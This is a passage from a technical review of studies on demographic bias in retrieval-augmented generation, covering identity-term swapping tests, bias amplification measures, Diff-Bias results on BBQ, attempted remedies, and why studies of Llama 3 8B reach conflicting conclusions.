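A tester can also keep a question fixed and change only a word for someone's identity. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 100 short texts and added 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each in turn. Small language models then labelled each text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, which the added term should not affect. The measure is:

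$$\text{change rate}=\frac{\text{number of changed outputs}}{\text{number of variations tested}}$$

If 3 of the 21 versions of a text get a different label from the original, its change rate is 3/21, or 14%.

The same rate can be calculated for the retrieved documents. Oliveira and colleagues searched a collection of online comments, some labeled "toxic", and counted a change whenever the number of toxic comments in the top four differed. This happened in 599 of 2,100 cases, or 28.5%. The count misses some changes, because the search could return four different comments with the same number of toxic ones. The medical study uses a more direct check, the overlap between the two result lists. If three of four documents are the same for a male and a female patient, the overlap is 75%.

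Part of the 28.5% may have nothing to do with identity, because adding any word to a text moves its embedding slightly and can change which documents the system retrieves. Adding a neutral term, such as "left-handed", would show how often that happens. The rate also doesn't show which group gets worse documents or answers.

### Amplification and transmission

Papers often report that retrieval "amplifies" bias, which can mean two things. *Amplification over the closed-book answer* means that answers with retrieval are more biased than the same model's answers without it. *Amplification over the documents* means that the answers are more biased than the documents the model received. *Transmission* means only that some of the documents' bias reaches the answers.

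Kim and colleagues' results show that a system can pass one test and fail the other. They gave each model one retrieved document per question and measured representation skew at every stage. Negative numbers in the table mean a skew towards men or, for politics, towards liberal views.

| Model and topic | Closed-book | Retrieved documents | With retrieval | Amplified over closed-book? | Amplified over documents? |
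|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gender | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B, gender | −0.61 | −0.25 | −0.56 | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B, politics | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.25 | Yes | No |

Retrieval made Llama 70B's answers slightly less skewed, but they were still more than twice as skewed as the documents. Gemma's answers moved towards the skew of its documents but stayed well short of it, so retrieval transmitted the documents' skew without amplifying it. The gender test had only 145 questions, so Llama 70B's improvement of 0.05 amounts to about four answers that named a woman instead of a man, and could be chance.

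Kim and colleagues found that a straight line describes the relation between the stages well:

$$R_b=s\cdot E_b+L_b+\epsilon$$

$R_b$ is the skew of the answers with retrieval, $E_b$ is the skew of the retrieved documents, $L_b$ is the skew of the closed-book answers, and $\epsilon$ is the error of the linear fit. The sensitivity $s$ measures how much the documents affect the answers. At $s = 0$ the documents' skew has no effect, and at $s = 1$ all of it carries over to the answers.

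Suppose the documents have a skew of −0.40, the closed-book answers have a skew of −0.30, and $s$ is 0.5. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the answers with retrieval have a skew of 0.5 × (−0.40) − 0.30 = −0.50. The system fails both tests, because this is more skewed than either the closed-book answers or the documents. But the model has passed on only half of the documents' skew and added its own. It would magnify the documents' skew only if $s$ were above 1.

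Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to several documents by giving each position in the prompt its own weight. When the weights differ, documents that are balanced on average can still bias the answers. If the document in first place is always about a woman and the one in second place always about a man, the average skew is 0. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the documents still push the answers 0.2 towards women. The formula assumes that the documents' effects add up, and it predicted the answers' skew well in 17 of the 24 settings that Zhao and colleagues tested.

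Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala measure amplification relative to the model's answers without retrieval. When the documents consisted entirely of gender stereotypes, the Diff-Bias of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on ambiguous questions rose from 10.02 to 24.01 (they multiply the score by 100). Documents that all repeat a stereotype would score close to 100 on the same scale, so the answers were far less biased than the documents.

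The overall balance of the retrieved documents cannot explain every case, however. With keyword search over a mixed collection, 46% of the retrieved documents were stereotypical, yet GPT-3.5's score rose from 5.16 to 17.41. The model may have followed stereotyped sentences more readily than those that contradicted a stereotype, but the experiment did not test this.

The sign of a score can also cause confusion. When Mistral 7B Instruct received documents that reversed the stereotypes, its score went from −2.83 to −10.47. Its lean against the stereotypes more than tripled, though the lower score could be mistaken for less bias. The change was within the margin of error, but it shows why a study should say whether it compares signed scores or only their sizes.

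### What these measures miss

Most of these tests offer fixed options, while real assistants write paragraphs. A multiple-choice test would miss the extra warning about unpaid rent that the housing assistant gives single parents. Judging free text usually requires a second language model, which may also be biased. For that reason, the group behind the position weights used multiple choice again for its questions about occupations and gender, as Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues explain in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They also argue that BBQ suits retrieval poorly because its scenes are fixed parts of the question. If a tester moved the scenes into a corpus, the search might not find the right one.

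**Intersecting identities.** The formulas for skew compare two groups at a time, and averages can hide a gap between smaller groups. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time for Black men and white women, and 70% of the time for Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, accuracy is 80% for men, women, Black users and white users. Comparing users by gender alone or by race alone would show no gap, even though accuracy is 20 points lower for Black women than for Black men. BBQ includes questions that combine race with gender or income, but Parrish and colleagues drew no conclusion from the results because they were too inconsistent.

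**Languages other than English.** BBQ covers stereotypes common in the United States, and translation alone does not make it valid elsewhere. The Korean team dropped 48 of the original templates, including one about Americans and guns, changed the stereotyped group in 42 and wrote 119 new ones. They kept another 107 with only a translation adapted to Korean culture, and none of those concern race, ethnicity or nationality. They also surveyed people in Korea to check that each stereotype existed there.

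Similar tests exist for Japanese (*JBBQ*, 2024), Indian languages (*BharatBBQ*, 2025) and Filipino (*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*, 2026). A retrieval test also needs documents that suit its questions. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala machine-translated their English documents into Chinese and Japanese. In the Chinese test, Christians were the stereotyped group in 81.5% of the disambiguated questions about religion, but only about 9% of the stereotyped documents were about Christians.

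An identity term should sometimes change the answer. Doctors advise against aspirin for children with flu because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition. A good search about aspirin for flu therefore returns different documents for an eight-year-old than for a 38-year-old. A system that returned the same documents for both would have a perfect overlap score but might miss the warning.

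Demographic parity in its original sense causes a similar problem. If a disease is twice as common in one group, a system that identified every patient correctly would flag that group at twice the rate and so violate demographic parity. The same system would satisfy equal opportunity, which compares flag rates only among patients who have the disease.

A difference between group averages doesn't justify a guess about one person. Parrish and colleagues note that older adults are more likely to have trouble hearing. But if a scene includes an older and a younger person and nothing shows who misheard, the correct answer is still "unknown".

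## Evidence that retrieval adds demographic bias

Suppose the housing assistant treats single parents worse because of the forum post in its corpus. For that to happen, the search must have retrieved the post, the model must have let it affect the answer, and the answer must be worse than the one the model would have given without documents. More generally, the argument that retrieval adds demographic bias has four premises:

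1. Retrievers return skewed documents.
2. Models follow the skew in those documents.
3. The answers end up more biased than the same model's closed-book answers.
4. This happens with ordinary corpora, and not only with collections that researchers filled with stereotypes.

Researchers have mostly tested these premises separately, on different models and different kinds of bias. A result that supports one premise may therefore come from a model for which another is false.

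### Whether retrievers return skewed documents

When Oliveira and colleagues added identity terms to texts, the number of toxic comments retrieved changed in 28.5% of cases. That is weaker evidence of skew than it sounds, because they counted a change in either direction as a failure. For example, a search failed whether adding "gay" to the text raised the number of toxic comments from one to two or lowered it from two to one.

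The corpus also made changes likely. It held about 140,000 online comments, roughly 8% of them toxic, and comments that insult a group usually name it. Adding the group's name to a search therefore probably moves such comments up the results.

Racial terms accounted for 47% of the changes, followed by sexual orientation (29%), gender (13%) and age (8%). Oliveira and colleagues conclude that racial terms carry the greatest risk, but they do not report how many of their 21 terms were racial. If ten were, racial terms made up 48% of the tests and would be expected to cause about 47% of the changes even if they were no riskier than the rest.

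The models' sentiment labels changed in 18% of cases for Mistral 7B, 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B. Oliveira and colleagues did not run the models without documents, but they note that an earlier test of models without retrieval found comparable rates, so much of the instability may come from the models rather than retrieval.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested retrievers more directly. One of their collections contained roughly equal numbers of stereotyped sentences and reversed versions of them, so an unskewed retriever would return about as many of one as the other. Stereotyped sentences made up 48.6% of the results from an OpenAI embedder and 46.0% from BM25 keyword search, but 59.1% from Contriever, another embedder.

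Skew can also appear in how highly a retriever ranks relevant documents. Wu, Li and colleagues searched Wikipedia for articles they knew to be relevant. The embedder E5-large ranked the relevant articles about women well below those about men, and the answers leaned towards men. With keyword search the answers leaned towards women, and with the smaller E5-base they were close to balanced. Different retrievers can therefore produce opposite skews from the same corpus.

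### Whether models follow the documents

To test this, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala collected 64,142 one-sentence documents about gender, race, age and religion, most of them from datasets made for research on stereotypes. A stereotyped sentence such as "women don't know how to drive" had an anti-stereotyped counterpart about men, so the researchers could search a stereotyped collection, an anti-stereotyped one, or a mixture. The system retrieved ten sentences for each BBQ question.

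The prompt called the sentences "social impressions" and warned that they might be biased or unrelated to the question. Most RAG prompts instead tell the model to rely on the documents, so the same sentences might do more harm in an ordinary system.

The table gives Diff-Bias, multiplied by 100, for ambiguous questions about gender. It covers seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Closed-book | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
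|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | −2.38 | 4.61 | −3.08 | −8.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.27 | 39.83 | 24.70 | 11.81 |
| LLM-jp 13B (Japanese) | 17.96 | 23.02 | 3.08 | 6.35 |

The stereotyped collection raised the bias score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the increase was clearly larger than the margin of error. Being large did not prevent the increase. Qwen 72B Instruct, for example, showed almost no bias without documents but had one of the larger increases with them.

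The mixed collection raised the scores of eight models and lowered those of the other eight. Most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance, but scores fell for all four models with closed-book scores above 17. Balanced documents may make answers less stereotyped when a model already leans strongly towards stereotypes.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala write that every model became less biased with the anti-stereotyped collection, but their own figures show that Qwen 72B Instruct, o4-mini and Qwen 7B Instruct did not. Qwen 7B Instruct's score barely changed (10.02 to 10.17).

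The strongest evidence that models follow the documents comes from varying the share of stereotyped sentences in the collection. As that share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, Qwen 7B Instruct's score rose from 10.17 to 11.50, 15.43, 20.73 and 24.01. Qwen 14B Instruct's score also rose at every step. Only the content of the documents changed, so it must have caused the rise.

The effect was much weaker on disambiguated questions, where the scene itself settled the answer. Stereotyped sentences then produced a clear change for only three of the 16 models (GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct and LLM-jp 13B). In the housing example, bias is much less of a risk when the tenant's file answers the question than when the assistant has to guess which tenant is unreliable.

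The researchers published separate scores for race, age and religion for six models. Stereotyped sentences raised 15 of these 18 scores. The three that fell were GPT-3.5's for age, from 41.79 to 32.61, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's for age and religion. Both models had high closed-book age scores, above 30, which left them less room to become more biased.

The results in other languages were similar. When the collection was machine-translated into Chinese, stereotyped sentences raised the average gender score of five models from 8.96 to 31.76. In Japanese, the gender score rose from 1.50 to 11.22, though the average score for age fell slightly.

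Stereotypes about one group also biased answers about others. The collection covered only four categories, but GPT-3.5 and Qwen 7B Instruct mostly became more biased on questions about nationality, disability and physical appearance too. For nationality questions, 68% of the retrieved sentences were about race. Removing stereotypes about one group from a corpus may therefore not protect that group, because the search can still return stereotypes about a related one.

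### Guesses in place of "unknown"

Diff-Bias can rise because a model's guesses lean further towards stereotypes, or because it guesses more often. The score is the product of the two:

$$\text{Diff-Bias}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{counter-stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{stereotyped}}+n_{\text{counter-stereotyped}}}$$

The score multiplies how often the model guesses by how far its guesses lean toward the stereotype. Suppose three-quarters of its guesses match the stereotype, a lean of 0.5. If it guesses on 2% of questions, its score is 0.01. If documents make it guess on 12%, the score rises sixfold to 0.06, although the guesses lean no further than before.

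Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala published both accuracy and Diff-Bias, so the percentage of each of the three kinds of answer can be calculated. The percentages below are for Qwen 72B Instruct on gender and assume that every answer other than "unknown" named one of the two people.

| Documents | Unknown | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Stereotyped | 86.2 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
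| Mixed | 89.4 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Anti-stereotyped | 84.1 | 8.3 | 7.5 |

With the anti-stereotyped collection, the model gave stereotyped answers to 8.3% of questions, compared with 0.6% without documents. Diff-Bias stayed low, at 0.79, only because counter-stereotyped guesses rose as well. By the same calculation, o4-mini gave stereotyped answers slightly more often with anti-stereotyped sentences (12.3%) than with stereotyped ones (11.6%).

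Retrieval can also add bias when the system decides for itself when to search. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala trained Qwen 7B Instruct with Self-RAG, a method that teaches a model to retrieve only when needed and to criticise what it finds. Its bias score rose from 6.95 without retrieval to between 15.7 and 17.6 with each of the three collections, so the balance of the documents made little difference.

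Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, argue that extra guessing makes even clean documents harmful. They tested Llama 7B, Llama 13B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on three tasks:

- predicting from a student's record whether a reading score was high or low
- answering BBQ questions
- continuing a conversation that opens with a person's identity, such as a Catholic grandmother's greeting

Each task had six collections, in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the items were unfair. Unfair student records gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. Unfair BBQ items paired an ambiguous scene with a stereotyped answer. Unfair conversations were those that a classifier rated as toxic.

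Bias generally rose with the share of unfair items, and a 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. The Llama models scored as fairer than the GPT models on the student records and on BBQ, but they answered fewer than half the BBQ questions correctly. Hu and colleagues suspect that the Llama models were answering almost at random, which can result in a bias score that looks fair.

Even when the collections contained no unfair items, all four models were less fair on the student records with retrieval than without it, and the two GPT models were more biased on BBQ questions about age, gender and socioeconomic status. The models also answered "unknown" less often and chose the biased option more often. Hu and colleagues infer that retrieved text makes a model more confident, so it gives a definite answer where it would otherwise have stayed neutral.

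The way the clean collections were built suggests a simpler explanation. Each fair BBQ item was a disambiguated scene followed by its correct answer. No item, fair or unfair, showed an ambiguous scene with "unknown" as the right answer. A model that follows the pattern of the retrieved examples will therefore name someone even when the scene is ambiguous.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala put four worked examples in the prompt, including ambiguous scenes answered with "not enough information". Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 71.8% to 81.3% without retrieved documents and from 56.1% to 61.5% with them.

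If girls in the real student records read better than boys, a model that learns from accurate records will predict high scores for girls more often. Under demographic parity, one of the measures Hu and colleagues used, that difference counts as unfair.

The claim that clean documents add bias therefore depends heavily on what "clean" means. But the extra guessing also appeared with Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's sentences, which were not worked examples, so Hu and colleagues' design is not its only cause.

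### Attempted remedies

Warnings and examples in the prompt did not reliably protect against bias. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tried three remedies with the stereotyped collection. The first was the set of four worked examples. The second was a two-step prompt. Its first step replaces words for social groups with placeholders and gets a provisional answer, and its second step asks for a final answer that ignores stereotypes. In the third, GPT-3.5 rewrote the retrieved sentences as a short neutral summary before the answering model read them. The table shows Diff-Bias on ambiguous gender questions.

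| Model | No remedy | Worked examples | Two-step prompt | Neutral summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.53 | 25.20 | 0.00 | 6.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 24.01 | 21.78 | 23.00 | 18.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13.99 | 13.63 | 20.44 | 9.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 4.61 | 2.43 | 16.76 | −3.42 |

The two-step prompt removed the bias in GPT-3.5 but made it much worse in both 14B models. Only the summary lowered the score of all four models, though Qwen 14B Instruct ended up almost as biased in the opposite direction.

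Hu and colleagues also found that summarising was the most effective of the four changes they tried. Switching to keyword search and adding a reranker made little difference, and expanding the query helped slightly. But they measured the effects by the toxicity of continued conversations, and summarising probably removes insulting words even when the stereotype remains.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's test also favoured summaries. The facts needed to answer were in the scene, never in the retrieved sentences, so a summary could lose details without making the answer worse. In a real system, a summary of a tenancy rule could drop the exception that decides the case.

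The researchers also retrained three models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair, here the less biased one. With stereotyped documents, the gender score fell from 24.01 to 21.68 for Qwen 7B Instruct, from 14.68 to 10.06 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 4.61 to 3.32 for Qwen 14B Instruct.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala recommend DPO as the more robust remedy, but these falls are modest, and two of the three are well within the margin of error. DPO also lowered Qwen 7B Instruct's closed-book score from 10.02 to 6.25, so the model's own answers became less biased. Measured against this lower baseline, the stereotyped documents added 15.4 points after the training, compared with 14.0 before it, so DPO did not make the model less sensitive to what it retrieved.

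### Ordinary corpora

Neither experiment shows what happens with the documents that real systems search. One used a corpus of one-line stereotypes, which few companies have, and Hu and colleagues built their collections from the same benchmarks that supplied the test questions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often seven models agreed with stereotyped statements, first without documents and then with ordinary text from Wikipedia or from web pages returned by a commercial search engine. The table shows the percentage of statements that each model agreed with. Each cell with documents gives the result for BM25 keyword search, then for the embedder Contriever.

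| Model | Closed-book | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 16.7 / 43.1 | 40.7 / 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 32.0 / 35.6 | 37.4 / 39.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 15.4 / 16.3 | 15.2 / 25.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 4.8 / 4.9 | 3.3 / 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 21.0 / 23.1 | 22.7 / 22.6 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2 | 1.9 / 4.9 | 3.6 / 5.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 |

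Retrieval made the two smaller Llama models agree with far more stereotypes and changed Mistral 7B only a little. The other four models agreed with fewer. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that model size determines the effect, and that retrieval mainly harms models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The fairest comparison is between the two Llama 3 models, which come from the same developer and each agreed with 5.9% of statements without retrieval. Retrieval at least doubled that figure for the 8B model in every setting and lowered it slightly for the 70B model.

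Stereotypes in Wikipedia are unlikely to have caused the rise for Llama 3.2 1B. The web pages came from a benchmark of questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge, so most of them were probably irrelevant to the statements. The irrelevant text may have made this very small model answer yes to every statement, which the test would count as bias.

Results for GPT-4o mini show how much the corpus matters. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it became more biased even with their clean collections. In another test, it agreed with about a quarter fewer stereotypes when its prompt included Wikipedia or web pages. The two tests measure different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a developer who read only the first would expect an ordinary corpus to cause harm that the second did not find.

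The evidence that both stereotyped and ordinary documents add bias is clearest for Llama 3 8B. Stereotyped sentences raised its gender score from 5.65 to 14.68, and ordinary documents at least doubled the number of stereotypes it agreed with. For larger models, the evidence supports only the claim about stereotyped documents. Qwen 72B and o4-mini followed such documents, but neither was included in the test with ordinary text. The larger models in that test became less biased, and Parihar and Cheng also found that retrieval reduced bias. The newest model in these experiments, o4-mini, dates from 2025.

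### Accuracy gaps with Wikipedia as the corpus

Retrieval could also add bias by improving answers about one group more than answers about another. Wu and colleagues tested this with 48 topics and Wikipedia articles about women, men, Europeans and non-Europeans. For each topic, the model saw the titles of two articles, such as one about a woman and one about a man, and had to say which was relevant. It could also answer "both", "neither" or that it lacked the information. The main tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct with five retrieved documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

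| Which article was relevant | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the woman's | 48.5 | 44.2 |
| Only the man's | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| Only the non-European one | 48.7 | 38.2 |
| Only the European one | 36.6 | 46.1 |
| Neither (woman and man) | 51.9 | 21.6 |
| Neither (non-European and European) | 54.9 | 24.0 |

Without documents, the model was almost equally accurate for women and men. With them, it was 3.8 points more accurate for men. Retrieval also reversed the gap between European and non-European articles and made it smaller. Without documents, the model was 12.1 points more accurate when the non-European article was the relevant one. With them, it was 7.9 points more accurate when the European one was.

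The 4,800 questions in each row come from only 48 topics, so the smaller gaps could reflect the choice of topics. The largest effect in the table is a drop in accuracy of about 30 points when neither article was relevant, rather than a gap between groups. Accuracy fell because the model became less likely to answer "neither", much as the models in the BBQ tests became less likely to answer "unknown".

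The direction of the gender gap also depended on settings that developers choose for other reasons. The answers strongly favoured women with one retrieved document but were nearly balanced with five. Replacing the 8B model with Llama 3 70B shifted them towards men.

Even the order of two relevant articles in the same prompt affected the gender gap. The researchers' gap measure was −0.13, a lean towards men, when the man's article came first, and −0.01 when the woman's did. Accuracy was about 96–97% either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

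Dehghan and McDonald report that retrieval usually widens accuracy gaps between groups of Wikipedia articles, rather than groups of people. They grouped the articles by the age of the topic, the age of the article, its popularity and the first letter of its title. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, and the researchers scored how closely the wording matched the original.

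Retrieval raised average scores, but not equally. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between the best and worst popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to 20.8 with keyword search. The gap shrank from 24.8 to 13.9 when it wrote titles for geography articles. Most of the gaps for titles in geography and military history also shrank, so retrieval widened the gaps mainly in article writing.

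The alphabetical groups serve as an accidental control, because there is no obvious reason for a system to discriminate by first letter. Yet Gemma's gap between these groups also grew when it wrote geography articles, from 4.0 points to 11.0. There were only 144 geography questions, or about 36 per group, so one group can easily score several points above another by chance. Chance could also explain some of the growth in the popularity gap.

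## Evidence that retrieval reduces bias, and why the studies disagree

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, argue that the one- or two-sentence documents used in earlier experiments are too simple to represent real retrieval. When they gave a model ordinary text instead, it became less biased on all three of their test sets.

### Less bias with ordinary text

The main model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each question, the system retrieved the five closest passages, each about 250 words long, from one of two general corpora. These were WikiText-103, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles, and a random 0.5% of C4, a very large collection of web pages.

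The first test set combines three older collections of sentence pairs: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. The model receives a sentence with a gap, such as "The chess player was BLANK", and two words to choose from. One word fits a stereotype (here "Asian") and the other does not ("Hispanic"). The score for a sentence is:

$$\text{bias}=\max\{0,\ \log P(s)-\log P(a)\}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability the model gives the stereotyped word, and $P(a)$ is the probability it gives the other word. The score is 0 whenever the other word is more probable.

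In the second test set, BOLD, the model continues the opening of a text about a person or group. Classifiers rate the texts for sentiment, toxicity, gendered language and respect. The score is the standard deviation of the results across groups. For example, if 30% of the texts about one religion and 20% of those about another are positive, the score is 7.1.

In the third, HolisticBias, the model replies to remarks such as "How do you feel about Deaf people?" The score measures how much the emotions in its replies differ between groups.

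| Test set | Closed-book | With Wikipedia | With web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| BOLD | 6.32 | 5.31 | 4.78 |
| HolisticBias | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The main strength of this result is that it covers three test sets with different tasks and scoring, and two corpora that differ widely in quality, so a quirk of one test cannot explain the whole pattern. The sentence-pair score fell for nine of ten kinds of bias and rose only for socioeconomic status. HolisticBias scores fell in all 13 categories. A second model, Mistral 7B, also became less biased on BOLD and HolisticBias.

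Bias increased in some cases that the averages don't show. With Wikipedia text, the gap between religions in how often Llama's responses to BOLD prompts were negative rose from 3.15 to 9.32.

### Limits of the result

Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment once, so the results come without a margin of error. They tested only two small models, released in 2023 and 2024. On the sentence pairs, Mistral 7B became slightly more biased, going from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web text.

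The sentence-pair score can also fall without any change in the direction of a model's preferences. Suppose a model favours the stereotyped word by a margin of 3 in one sentence and the other word by 3 in the next. It has no overall lean, but its average score is 1.5. If retrieved text makes it less certain and both margins shrink to 2, the score falls to 1.0. Some of Llama's drop from 2.72 to 2.33 could therefore reflect lower confidence rather than weaker stereotypes. Diff-Bias avoids this problem because stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers cancel out.

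The wording of the prompts raises two more doubts. In the published template, the stereotyped word comes first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would appear biased. The prompt with documents also adds the phrase "Based on the previous documents", and Parihar and Cheng did not test that phrase separately from the documents.

### Reasoning step by step

When the researchers asked Llama to explain its reasoning before choosing a word, retrieval no longer reduced bias.

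| How the model answered | Closed-book | With Wikipedia | With web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Reasoning barely changed the closed-book score, so the increase came from combining reasoning with documents. Retrieval raised the score for seven of the ten kinds of bias and lowered it for disability, physical appearance and sexual orientation.

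Parihar and Cheng suggest that writing a justification can reinforce a stereotype that the model would otherwise show only weakly. The scoring may also contribute, because a model is probably more confident in a word after arguing for it, and wider margins raise the score even if they are equally common in both directions.

They also tested whether the written reasoning influenced the answer by cutting the reasoning off at several points and making the model answer from what remained. These early answers matched the final one only 60% of the time, which suggests that the reasoning affected the choice. This result does not show that the documents caused the increase in bias.

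*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that built-in reasoning greatly reduced bias in the GPT and Claude models it tested but made no significant difference in the Gemini and Llama models. The tests covered 15 stereotypes, such as an association between race and guilt, and did not involve retrieval. The increase in bias in Llama 3 8B may therefore be a weakness of small models that reason only because the prompt tells them to, and it is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

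### Opposite results from nearly the same model

Several of the conflicting studies tested Llama 3 8B or its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline in each row of the table is the same model's answer without retrieved documents.

| Study | Model | Corpus | Text per prompt | Measure | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parihar and Cheng | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wikipedia; web text | 5 passages of 250 words | Margin for the stereotyped word | 2.72 | 2.33; 2.31 |
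| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia; web pages | 3 passages of 512 tokens | Stereotypes the model agrees with | 5.9% | 15–16%; 15–25% |
| Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Stereotyped sentences; mixed sentences | 10 sentences | Diff-Bias on ambiguous gender questions | 5.65 | 14.68; 6.80 |
| Wu, Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wikipedia | 5 passages of 100 words | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | +0.6 points | −3.8 points |
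| Kim and colleagues, gender | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wikipedia | 1 passage | Skew towards men (negative) | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| Kim and colleagues, politics | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Political texts | 1 passage | Skew towards liberal views (negative) | −0.85 | −0.50 |

Retrieval reduced bias in Parihar and Cheng's test and the politics test but increased it in the others. Model size cannot explain the difference, because all the models have 8 billion parameters.

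Differences in the corpus explain part of the disagreement. Llama's Diff-Bias more than doubled with stereotyped sentences but rose only slightly with a mixture of stereotyped and reversed ones. A general corpus contains far fewer stereotypes than either collection, so one would expect a smaller effect. But the corpus doesn't explain why Parihar and Cheng's results conflict with those of Zhang, Li and colleagues, since both teams used Wikipedia and general web text.

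Passage length does not explain that conflict either, because the total lengths are similar. Five passages of 250 words come to 1,250 words, and three passages of 512 tokens come to roughly 1,150 words if a token is about three-quarters of a word.

The difference in what the studies measured is a more likely cause of the disagreement. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it agreed with stereotyped statements, and without retrieved documents it declined to agree with 94% of them. That high rate probably reflects training to reject offensive statements, and a long block of unrelated text might weaken the effect of that training. In Parihar and Cheng's test, the model had to choose between two words and had no statement to reject. The first test therefore measures how readily the model endorses a stereotype, while the second measures how strongly it associates a group with a trait.

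Mistral 7B's results support this explanation. With the same two corpora, retrieval increased the model's bias on the sentence pairs but reduced it on BOLD and HolisticBias, so changing the test alone was enough to reverse the conclusion.

Two bias scores can move in opposite directions even when they are based on similar sentences. *Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the gender questions from StereoSet, one of Parihar and Cheng's three sources of sentence pairs. Its score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped option, so 50 is neutral. With ordinary retrieval, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 57.70 to 58.93, while Parihar and Cheng's gender score for the same family of model fell from 2.11 to 1.66. These results can both be true if the model chose the stereotyped option slightly more often but by a smaller margin.

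The effect of retrieval also depends on how biased the model's closed-book answers are. In Kim and colleagues' politics test, Llama's closed-book skew of −0.85 was close to the limit of −1, so documents could reduce it much more than they could increase it. Llama 3 8B agreed with only 5.9% of stereotypes closed-book, so retrieval could not lower that score much. But the starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 70B also started at 5.9% and improved.

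None of these studies applied another study's test to its own retrieved passages. Running both the agreement test and the word-choice test on one model with the same documents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

### Whether ordinary text dilutes stereotypes

Parihar and Cheng propose that varied outside text interrupts a model's tendency to choose stereotypes. Their evidence is a set of correlations between the bias scores and features of the answers, such as toxicity, sentiment and respect. Many, but not all, of these correlations weakened with retrieval. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.14 without retrieval, almost zero with Wikipedia and 0.20 with web text. These correlations cannot show why the bias scores fell.

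Alternatively, the passages may have worked mainly because they were off topic. A search for the chess sentence probably returns text about tournaments and famous players, with nothing about whether Asian or Hispanic people play chess. Adding more than a thousand words of any text might weaken the influence of stereotypes learned in training. This is conjecture, because Parihar and Cheng did not test random passages.

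Wikipedia and web text lowered the sentence-pair score by almost the same amount, as expected if off-topic text dilutes stereotypes. But in the test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the web pages that made Llama 3.2 1B agree with far more stereotypes were probably off topic too, so such text is unlikely to dilute stereotypes in every model and on every test.

Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length would test the idea directly. If bias fell just as much, the content of the retrieved passages would not explain the reduction.

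### What the linear formula can predict

Kim and colleagues' formula, $R_b=s\cdot E_b+L_b+\epsilon$, relates the skew of the answers ($R_b$) to the skew of the documents ($E_b$) and the closed-book skew ($L_b$), so it might seem to predict whether retrieval will increase or reduce bias. To test the relationship, they trained 60 versions of an embedder for gender and 60 for politics, each retrieving documents with a different skew. They chose 20 from each set and connected each to six language models, making 240 systems. For each model and topic, the results lay close to a straight line with slope $s$.

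The formula works less well for the step from no retrieval to retrieval. For Llama 3.1 8B and gender, setting the noise to zero gives:

$$-0.62=s\times(-0.25)-0.52,\quad\text{so}\quad s=0.4$$

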